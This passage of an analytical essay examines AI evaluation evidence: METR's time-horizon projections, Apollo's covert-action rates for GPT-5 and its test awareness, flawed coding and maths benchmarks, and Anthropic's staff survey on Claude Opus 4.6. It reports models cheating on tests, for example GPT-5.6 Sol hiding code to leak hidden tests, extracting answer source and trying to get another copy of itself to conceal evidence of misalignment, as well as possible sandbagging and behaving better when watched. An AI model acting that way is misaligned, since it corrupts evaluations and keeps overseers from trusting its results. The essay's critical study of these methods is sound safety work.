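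Even if OpenAI truthfully reported "no known evidence" contradicting METR's results, it may never have looked for any, and the results could still be wrong. The chance that the assumption holds is therefore lower than the chance that OpenAI answered honestly. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies rarely make structured claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or refute. A claim that there is "no particular reason to expect" something is hard to refute. The statement about human oversight of security functions is more definite, and an auditor with enough access could test it.

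Still, METR's questions to the developer were useful. Every evaluation of this kind relies on assumptions about training and elicitation, whether or not the evaluator writes them down. A written answer gives later investigators something specific to check and gives the developer a reason to be careful.

### The projection to April 2026

METR used the bootstrap to generate many plausible pairs, each combining a growth rate for the horizons of OpenAI's models with a current horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It extrapolated each pair from 60 days before the model's release, in case OpenAI was already using an equally capable model internally. It took the 97.5th percentile of the results for each future date as the worst case, which was 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026.

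The worst-case horizon is about five times the measured one. April 2026 was roughly seven months after the backdated start. In that time, the measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would grow to about 5.4 hours if horizons doubled every seven months, as in METR's longer-run trend, or to about 9 hours if they doubled every four months, as in its more recent trend. The worst case is higher because it allows for a longer starting horizon as well as fast growth.

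METR believes most reasonable ways of doing the projection would give less than 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as its upper bound. It considers even 20 hours too short for either danger. It argues that to speed up researchers tenfold, AI would have to do nearly all the engineering with little supervision, because reading and correcting code in detail often takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. An agent that fails half of its 20-hour tasks would need more supervision than that.

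METR didn't apply its sensitivity analyses to the projection, but a rough calculation is possible because the projected horizon is proportional to the starting horizon. Counting reward hacks as successes would raise the worst case from 13.4 to about 19 hours, and leaving out the seven tasks as well would raise it to about 26. This calculation ignores the effect of the same changes on older models, and METR has good reasons for not counting cheating as success. But it shows that the 20-hour bound depends on how METR scored the runs. The bound also leaves little room for a missed elicitation technique, since the worst case would reach about 20 hours if the true starting horizon were 1.5 times the measured one. METR doesn't say what horizon would have changed its conclusion, so a reader can't tell how much exceeding 20 hours would matter.

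The projection also assumes no break in the trend, such as an exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power. METR says it can't rule out such breaks but gives no probability for one. Its "very low" estimate is therefore conditional, and readers can't convert it into an unconditional one without supplying that probability.

Later measurements can test the projection only loosely. METR lists no evaluation report on an OpenAI model between November 2025 and June 2026. In June, two months after the projection's date, METR (2026) estimated about 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol under its standard scoring, which it did not consider robust. According to The Decoder, METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. That is also below the worst case, but the projection used the growth rate of OpenAI's models and made no claim about Anthropic's.

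The last step of the argument assumes that agents do worse in real work than on benchmarks. METR had some evidence for this from its own trial, described in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster. A year later, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data released by OpenAI and Google show their agents handling much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark horizons suggest. This supports the direction of METR's premise, but Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, and the size of the gap may differ between companies.

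### When the model recognises the test

METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could fairly easily tell when it was doing a METR task, and admitted that it had no great way to rule out deliberate underperformance. Underperformance would make the measured time horizon too low, but in a test of a model's conduct, even the direction of the bias can be uncertain.

Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports how often GPT-5, the predecessor model, took covert actions in 24 simulated settings. Covert actions are deceptive acts such as giving an auditor false measurements. The average rate was 2.46%, compared with 5.12% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. But GPT-5 reasoned about how the task would be graded in 48.0% of all samples, and in 14.4% it reasoned that the task was a test of its alignment or ethics.

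In OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research reported that GPT-5 took fewer covert actions in samples where it recognised an alignment test, and inferred that this awareness improved the model's behaviour. Apollo later repeated the analysis with better grading and withdrew the inference. The correlation across all 3,110 samples remained, but it was tiny (r = −0.051) and came from differences between the settings. If the model often recognises one setting as a test and rarely acts covertly in it, but rarely recognises another and often acts covertly there, pooling the two produces a negative correlation even if recognition has no effect in either. Within single settings, Apollo mostly found no significant relationship, and in one, awareness was associated with *more* covert actions.

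The withdrawal doesn't show that awareness of being tested has no effect, and Apollo still can't rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in its tests than in use. The rate GPT-5 would have shown if it had recognised none of the tests therefore remains uncertain.

Of the covert actions, 7.2% came from samples with signs that the model had recognised an alignment test. The other 92.8% came from samples without such signs, and they make up 0.928 × 2.46% ≈ 2.3% of all samples. Those can stay in the count. In the 14.4% of samples with signs of recognition, nobody knows what the model would have done otherwise. It might have acted covertly in none of them or in all of them:

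Low end: 2.3% + 0% = 2.3%

High end: 2.3% + 14.4% = 16.7%

If reasoning about grading also counts as recognition, the range becomes 0.7% to 48.7%. In general, let c be the share of all samples in which the model misbehaved without recognising the test, and R the share in which it recognised the test. The rate then lies between c and c + R, a range of width R that running more samples doesn't shrink.

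An evaluator can narrow the range by adding premises. If the recognised tests are otherwise just like the rest, the rate is 2.3% divided by 85.6%, or about 2.7%. But Apollo found large differences between its settings, which makes that premise doubtful. If recognition never makes the model behave worse, the low end of the range rises to the measured 2.46%. The setting with the opposite correlation gives some reason to doubt this premise too, though Apollo attributes that correlation to GPT-5's tendency to reason more deeply about the ethical conflict when it goes on to act covertly.

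These bounds are approximate because Apollo averaged the covert-action rate over settings but pooled the awareness figures over samples. They also count only recognition that the model stated. If the model silently recognised most of the tests, R is much larger, and if R is 100%, the range runs from zero to 100%. GPT-5 therefore deceived about half as often as o3 in Apollo's tests, but extending that finding to situations that neither model takes for a test requires a premise about recognition. Apollo hopes to test that premise directly by making some versions of a setting look more like an evaluation than others, or by changing the model's reasoning about whether it is being evaluated.

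### METR's later reports

METR had first used its list of questions, which it called an "assurance checklist", on GPT-5 in August 2025. METR says OpenAI's answers made it more confident that the test results weren't misleading. By November, METR was publishing the assumptions and answers side by side and marking them as unverified.

METR then extended the approach to several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risks from AI agents used inside AI companies. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June drew on updated answers to key claims from that pilot's questionnaire. But the published summary only lists the answers among the things OpenAI provided, without matching them to assumptions or indicating whether METR checked any of them, so readers learn less on this point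 than they did from the November table.

In the autumn, METR mostly identified its sources for a report as a whole rather than claim by claim. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state at the top of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They add that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither. A reader can infer that every fact about Anthropic in the review comes from Anthropic, but not which facts the reviewers' conclusion depends on most. Two days later, METR published a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring system and flagged a single claim as OpenAI's. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problems affecting its live safeguards, and METR said that it had not evaluated this, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring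 system*.

Meanwhile, METR was gaining access that let it check more for itself. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic had said in August that it didn't believe its models were yet doubling the pace of progress, and had invited METR to examine that claim.

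In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR couldn't have reached the second conclusion if it had taken Anthropic's statement as true, as it did with OpenAI's a year earlier.

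METR also allowed for more than sampling error when it estimated the speed-up. It found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to passages quoted by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It judged the speed-up in progress itself to be "around twice", and said that it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. METR also separated some of what it had heard from what it had found. For example, it said it had been told that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people.

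Readers can check much less of this than METR could. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and it lists which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The redactions covered the reasoning behind METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Rodriguez notes that METR admits readers must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. In the OpenAI assessment, both METR and its readers had taken the developer's word. In the Anthropic assessment, METR had seen the evidence but readers had to trust its interpretation, although METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

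## GPT-5.6 Sol and SWE-bench: results that depend on what counts as a pass

On most AI benchmarks, a program checks the model's answer and records a pass or a failure. The evaluator relies on the premise that a pass means the model solved the task and a failure means it didn't, but either can be wrong. A false pass is a pass on a task the model didn't solve, for instance because it found the answer key. A false failure is a correct solution that the tests reject. METR found 14 false passes when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and counting them as successes lengthened the model's time horizon by about 40%. Seven months later, the choice of whether to count false passes as successes changed another result more than twentyfold.

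### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model. METR detected a higher rate of reward hacking, which it calls cheating, than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

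METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways. Each measures the model's ability only if a different premise about what the model would have done without cheating is true.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard) | about 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h | It would have failed every time |
| Discarded | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h | It would have done as well as in its honest runs at tasks of similar length |
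| Counted as successes | over 270 h | none given | It would have succeeded every time |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The top and bottom rows form a range like the one for GPT-5's covert actions, which came from counting all the unknown cases one way and then all the other. But 11.3 hours is a lower bound only if METR caught all the cheating, because any run it missed still counts as a success. In some of the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR warns that if future models show much less misbehavior, they may have learned to avoid detection. A fall in flagged runs could therefore mean fewer false passes or more undetected ones.

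Which row to use depends on the question. Someone deploying the model for programming work needs to know how often it does the job as asked, so she should count cheating as failure. That row can't give an upper limit on what the model could do, because a model that cheats on a task may also be able to solve it without cheating.

How cheating is counted also affects rankings. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that METR had earlier put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. GPT-5.6 Sol's point estimate is below that if cheating counts as failure and far above it if cheating counts as success. Models also differ widely in how often they cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives Claude Opus 5.5 an 11% probability of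 cheating and Grok 78%. On a benchmark where nobody checks for cheating, a pass by one model may therefore be weaker evidence of ability than a pass by another.

### Why discarding runs widens the interval

Excluding the tainted runs produced an interval whose upper end is almost 900 times its lower end. METR explains that the exclusion left it with no data for several informative long tasks.

For a strong model, the point at which the fitted curve crosses 50% lies among the longest tasks, and only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Without results on long tasks, METR has to extend the curve from shorter ones, which the model nearly always completes. Suppose, for illustration, that the remaining runs show a 90% success rate on four-hour tasks. Under METR's formula, the horizon is then

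h = 4 × 9^(1/b) hours

where b is the steepness of the curve. If b is 1.5, the horizon is 17 hours. If b is 0.8, it is 62 hours, and if b is 0.4, it is 972 hours. All three curves pass through 90% at four hours, and only results on longer tasks could show which is right. When METR resamples the tasks to get its interval, some samples contain so few failures on long tasks that the curve is almost flat and crosses 50% thousands of hours out. The upper end of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, although no task in the suite takes more than 30 hours.

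Discarding the runs where the model cheated may also bias the estimate. If the model cheats mostly when it can't find an honest solution, the remaining runs tend to be the ones it found easier, and the 71-hour estimate is too high. The interval doesn't account for this possible bias.

### Why the three figures shouldn't be averaged

The mean of the three figures is about 117 hours if we treat "over 270" as exactly 270. The geometric mean, which suits quantities that differ by large factors, is about 60. Neither average describes the model under any of the three premises.

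Averaging measurements of the same quantity helps when their errors are independent, because the errors partly cancel. These three estimates use the same runs and differ only in a premise. Averaging them gives each premise a weight of one third only because METR tried three treatments, and a fourth treatment would change the average. A reader who assigned a probability to each premise could combine the estimates by the law of total probability, but METR gives no basis for those probabilities.

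An evaluator could narrow the range by closing the loopholes and running the same tasks again. Anthropic did this with the eleven BrowseComp problems, and its model still solved eight. METR mentions no such reruns in its summary. Without them, the best way to report the result is to give all three estimates side by side and state how cheating was treated in each, as METR did.

### How METR reached a conclusion anyway

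METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It also judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. METR based these conclusions on other evidence, namely benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

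The argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max depended on time horizons staying under 20 hours. It can't be repeated for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the interval for that model's time horizon extends to 40 hours even when cheating is counted as failure.

Both substitutes have weaknesses. The scores came from the developer, and false passes or false failures could distort them too. The trend is a reasonable starting point, but it can't show whether a model has departed from it, and a reading of 270 hours suggests that this one may have. Trends also change, as METR found when it later assessed the acceleration of research at Anthropic. That finding makes the trend a less reliable guide to any single model, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of the trend, since Anthropic is a different company.

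METR's conclusion was still probably right. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives METR's results for public models on tasks relevant to AI research. One task was to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. They found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If public models couldn't design useful evaluations in November, it is unlikely that one of them could have automated AI research in June. But the time-horizon test contributed little to METR's conclusion, because someone who had seen only the trend and OpenAI's scores would have reached the same one.

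### Tests that reject correct solutions

False failures make a model look weaker than it is. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets the code and a description of a problem, and it passes if its changes pass tests it can't see. The project's developers wrote those tests to check one specific fix. In one problem, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs, only one of which is in the description.

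OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 the tests required specific implementation details, in 26 they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and seven had other faults.

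The 59% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because a model often failed them. A test that rejects correct solutions makes failure more likely, so flawed problems were bound to be overrepresented. The audit found flaws in 82 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems, or about 16%. That is a minimum, because the 362 problems it didn't cover may also have flaws. O3 solved those consistently, so their tests accept at least one solution, but they may also accept wrong ones, which an audit of failures can't detect.

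Even with only about 16% of the problems flawed, a model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. That might have reflected a slowdown in AI progress, but it could equally have meant that models were running out of problems they could pass.

Models could also pass some of the flawed problems by recalling material from their training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for certain tasks.

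So one score can contain both kinds of error. From a score of 80.9% alone, we can't tell whether a model solved about 97% of the sound problems and passed none of the 82 flawed ones, or solved only about 89% of the sound problems and passed 31 of the flawed ones from memory.

Experts had also checked the premise about scoring. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three of them reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove those with unfair tests, but the remaining 500 still included at least these 82. Readers therefore learn little from a note that the scoring has been "verified" unless it also explains how the scoring was checked and how many errors the check would probably miss.

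### SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final judgement, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, working separately from the agents, and this review found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of tasks are broken applies to the whole benchmark because the filter covered every task, though it may have missed some broken ones.

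The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. But the engineers considered only 482 tasks sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' count, it must have passed at least 56. Some of these passes could be incomplete solutions, which some tasks accept because their tests check too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks, and the agents in 4.1%, about 30. Even if the model passed all of those, that leaves at least 36 passes by the engineers' count, or 26 by the agents', on tasks faulted mainly for something else, such as overly strict tests or a misleading description. The model may have guessed what those tests required, or it may have seen the answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the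 projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Broken tasks can raise or lower a model's score, so nobody can say whether 80.3% is too high or too low.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had a simpler fault in that many of its problems contained errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the group corrected 135 of the original 350 problems in June 2026 and removed 12 more, for a total of 42%. These included 19 of the 50 hardest problems. If the errors in those 19 had each caused a right answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the hardest 50.

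Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same. That makes sense, because a wrong answer key penalises every model that finds the right answer. Comparisons between models are less reliable when the error depends on how a model behaves, as it does with cheating.

### From passes to hours

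A time horizon also depends on the curve that METR fits to the passes and failures, so it can be wrong even if each of those is scored correctly. In March, METR (2026) published a note on its modelling assumptions after correcting a mistake. Its software had included a penalty that made the curves slightly too flat. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones.

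The note also shows that a false failure can make a model look more capable. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten it, and it then crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR's researcher changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9. A broken five-minute task that rejects correct answers could therefore lengthen the estimated horizon.

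Other changes had an even larger effect on the same model:

| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 h |
| Counted all tasks under 15 minutes as passed | 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the estimated lengths of tasks | 7 h 38 min |
| Used only the tasks that METR keeps private | 7 h 11 min |
| Used only private tasks and adjusted for errors in length | 5 h 20 min |

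METR stresses that the adjustment for task lengths is very uncertain. The drop on private tasks could mean that the model was trained on the public ones, but Anthropic told METR that it wasn't, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR's researcher suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the published interval as 5.3 to 60.6 hours, and all five figures lie within it. But every alternative in the table shortens the horizon, so the interval could contain the true value and still be centred too high.

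The underlying problem is a shortage of long tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured how long people take on only five of them and estimated the rest. Running the model more times on each task doesn't help much, because the results tend to repeat. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third and always failed another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. One of the method's main developers at METR admitted having no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. By February, METR (2026) called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated, and in May it added a warning to its public chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

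*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a later outside analysis, tested the effect of uncertainty in the human completion times. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were less stable, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts made horizons 28–47% longer, whereas METR's adjustment for task lengths had shortened them.

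In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questioned the time-horizon scale by refitting the results of 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. He found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Naam attributes part of the gap between benchmarks and real work to selection, because tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed tend to be more clear-cut.

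### What the scores should have carried

Before the audits, anyone reporting a SWE-bench Verified score should have said that a pass meant the model's code passed tests written for someone else's fix. They should also have said who had checked those tests and whether anyone had looked for signs that the model had been exposed to the answers.

An evaluator can go further and estimate the errors. She draws one random sample from the recorded passes and another from the recorded failures, and has engineers judge each attempt. Let s be the score, f the share of passes that are false and g the share of failures that are false. The corrected score is

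s × (1 − f) + (1 − s) × g

Suppose a model scores 80%, and the engineers find that 5% of its passes and 40% of its failures are false. The corrected score is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 84%. If they read 100 passes and 100 failures chosen at random, the sampling error is about four percentage points either way. Random sampling avoids the selection effect in the SWE-bench Verified audit.

If she can't do this, she can at least publish a warning. In May 2026, a month before it released the corrected problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI said it believed most of the flags were valid and would publish new scores once people had checked the flags. The eventual figure was 42%, but the notice had already given readers good reason to suspect that the existing scores were too low.

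## Claude Opus 4.6: a risk conclusion based on a survey of 16 employees

By February 2026, Anthropic's newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did so well on most of the company's automated tests of research ability that the tests could no longer show that it couldn't replace a researcher. Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees instead, and its *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research and development (R&D) was "very low".

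The feared catastrophe begins with AI doing most of the work of advancing a field such as robotics, energy, cyberwarfare or AI itself. Progress might then be fast enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or models with dangerous goals might use the new technology to take control. Anthropic's staff had not agreed on a probability for this, but thought it at least plausible once AI could do nearly everything that human researchers do. The argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little of this risk has three steps:

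1. Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating AI research.
2. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, and it serves as an early warning for other fields.
3. The risk from automated R&D in any field is therefore very low.

For the first step, Anthropic had hoped to use "rule-out" scores, below which a model presumably can't do an entry-level researcher's job. On one set of research tasks, the designer had set the rule-out score at 0.6, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. On another set, Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and found steady progress, but had low confidence in that finding.

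The remaining evidence was the survey, in which Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model run commands and work through long tasks). According to the Risk Report, none of them believed it met this threshold.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines this argument using survey questions that Anthropic had not published. METR sent Anthropic two versions of the review on 27 April. The original covers the Risk Report as it then stood, and the updated one accounts for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original.

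### What "under 50%" leaves open

The lowest answer staff could give to the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 0.1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. If every respondent gives that answer, their average probability can be anywhere from 0 to just under 50%.

More respondents wouldn't narrow that range, because a thousand people who all think 1% would produce the same results as a thousand who all think 45%. METR therefore treats the small sample as a minor issue and the coarse answer options as a significant one.

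If there is a nearly 50% chance that the model could replace a researcher, the risk of catastrophe is very low only if catastrophe is unlikely even with such a model. Anthropic doesn't define "very low", so this calculation assumes it means at most 1 in 1,000 and excludes catastrophes that don't require this ability. The probability of catastrophe given the ability can then be at most 0.22% if the model has a 45% chance of having the ability, but as high as 10% if that chance is 1%. Anthropic doesn't estimate the probability of catastrophe given the ability, so its argument depends on the model being unlikely to have the ability, which the survey can't establish.

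The survey question was about an entry-level researcher, but the danger arises when AI can do nearly everything that researchers do. This difference counts in Anthropic's favour. A model that could do nearly everything could presumably also do an entry-level researcher's work, so the chance of full automation is lower than whatever chance the respondents had in mind, though nobody asked them how much lower.

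METR recommends adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. If everyone had picked the under-1% option, the average would have been below 1%, and the survey would have supported a risk conclusion close to "very low", provided the staff were good judges.

### The five answers that Anthropic queried

At first, only 11 of the 16 respondents chose the lowest option. Anthropic messaged the other five directly and reported that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four ended up below 50%. The fifth never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but had still included them in its statement that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR rated this as a significant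 issue in its original review.

The follow-up changed what the survey could support. Since the lowest option covered everything under 50%, the other options presumably meant 50% or more. On the first answers, then, the group's average was at least

5 × 0.50 / 16 ≈ 16%

which is too high to call very unlikely. After the follow-up, with 15 people under 50% and one unknown, the average could be anywhere from zero to about

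(15 × 0.50 + 1 × 1.00) / 16 ≈ 53%

So the survey is compatible with a very small chance only if the follow-up conversations corrected real misunderstandings.

The employees whose answers implied more risk may well have misread the question. The threshold is demanding because an entry-level researcher has to manage projects over weeks, and it is easy to confuse this with doing most of a researcher's short tasks. But Anthropic queried only those employees. Some of the other 11 may also have misread the question, for instance by picturing a more senior researcher, and a check that leaves them out can only lower the result. Anthropic could have avoided this by querying everyone, or a random sample of both groups. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was similarly one-sided, since it examined only problems that a model often failed.

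METR had a different worry, that employees might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than on a form. It considered this a minor issue. It saw no sign of strong pressure, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

The wording of the survey could also have led staff to understate the model's abilities. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is the next of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which require stricter safeguards as models become more capable. Staff read at the start that their answers were a main input on "ruling out or in ASL-4", and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thinks this bias is plausible and recommends neutral wording, but nobody has measured the effect.

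The survey also specified "modest" improvements to scaffolding and tools, but the Risk Report left that word out, which makes the result sound stronger than it was. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that some respondents thought Opus 4.6 might already be close to the threshold with sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tools. On one automated test, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance compared with the standard one. The survey result is therefore a conditional estimate, and one of its premises is that scaffolding improves no more than modestly within three months.

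A sentence that claims only what the survey shows would be:

Anthropic asked 16 staff how likely it was that Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. After Anthropic questioned five of them about their answers, 15 of the 16 put the chance below 50%, and one did not directly answer.

### How well staff can judge

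Even with better answer options, the survey would measure only what staff believed. METR doubts that people accurately estimate AI's effect on their own work. It bases this on its 2025 trial, in which 16 developers took 19% longer with AI tools. They had expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed that they had saved 20%.

The tools have improved since. In February 2026, METR reported in a follow-up that it thought AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but it couldn't measure the effect reliably, partly because some developers avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without AI. The follow-up changes the estimate of how the tools affect developers' speed, but it doesn't show that developers have become better at judging that effect.

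The developers in the trial overestimated AI. If Anthropic's staff did the same, Opus 4.6 was further from replacing a researcher than they thought, which would help Anthropic's case. But the trial tested people's estimates of their own speed, whereas Anthropic asked its staff to forecast what a model could do with better scaffolding. METR is especially sceptical of such forecasts from people who haven't spent much time with the model, and those people could easily underestimate it. Some of the staff's experience was also with versions of Opus 4.6 that hadn't finished training.

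Individual judgements in the survey appear to have varied widely. Staff estimated that the model had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. The mean was 152%, according to a passage of the system card quoted in *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026). The staff were using the same model at the same company, but their jobs differ, so part of that spread may be real. If much of it is error, there is little reason to trust the same people's forecasts to within a few percentage points.

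The employees' descriptions of the model's weaknesses are better evidence than their votes. They found that Opus 4.6 couldn't manage ambiguous, week-long tasks by itself, lacked the context to set priorities, and had trouble revising its plans when it learned something new. Other people can test each of these claims, which together explain why the model would fail at the job.

### Other fields, and speed without full automation

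The second step of the argument, from AI research to every other field, is an untested premise. If AI automated some other dangerous field first, a warning based on AI research would come too late. METR thinks Anthropic is probably right that AI research would be automated first, but says the report should have argued for this claim. METR didn't investigate the claim deeply, because it lacks expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It suggests comparing AI with human experts in each field, running trials of how much AI helps them, or asking experts who have tried to automate their own work.

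Anthropic already had some evidence of this kind. In a trial in Anthropic's system card, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology wrote plans for new biological work. Those with a Claude model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but the expert graders didn't broadly consider any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Virology protocols that experts wrote with Opus 4.6's help contained an average of 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18, compared with Anthropic's rule-out threshold of 1.8. These trials tested how much the model helps people, not whether it can replace them, but the results suggest that biology was not about to be automated.

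The evidence on cybersecurity is less reassuring. Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's own tests in that field, so none of them could show that the model fell short in cyberwarfare, one of the fields named in the threat description. In internal testing, it also showed signs of abilities that Anthropic had expected to appear later. These results don't mean that it could automate the development of cyberweapons. The Risk Report's section on automated R&D discusses neither the biology trials nor the cyber results.

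METR also objects that AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it. If models did all the programming, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could become dangerously fast. The survey can't rule this out, because its key question was about replacing a researcher completely. METR therefore said it was "uncertain" whether showing that Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research is enough to call the risk low.

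### A true conclusion and a supported one

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based only on the evidence in the original report. METR also relied on outside evidence, since it had tested the model itself and the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately given METR examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which METR found helpful but insufficient without the outside evidence.

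The outside evidence for this claim is fairly strong. METR's time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is uncertain, but METR's alternative analyses only shortened it, and it fits the staff's observation that the model couldn't manage week-long projects. The lack of user reports that the model has automated a whole field is harder to weigh. A model that could do so would probably attract attention, but a company or government that managed it might not disclose it.

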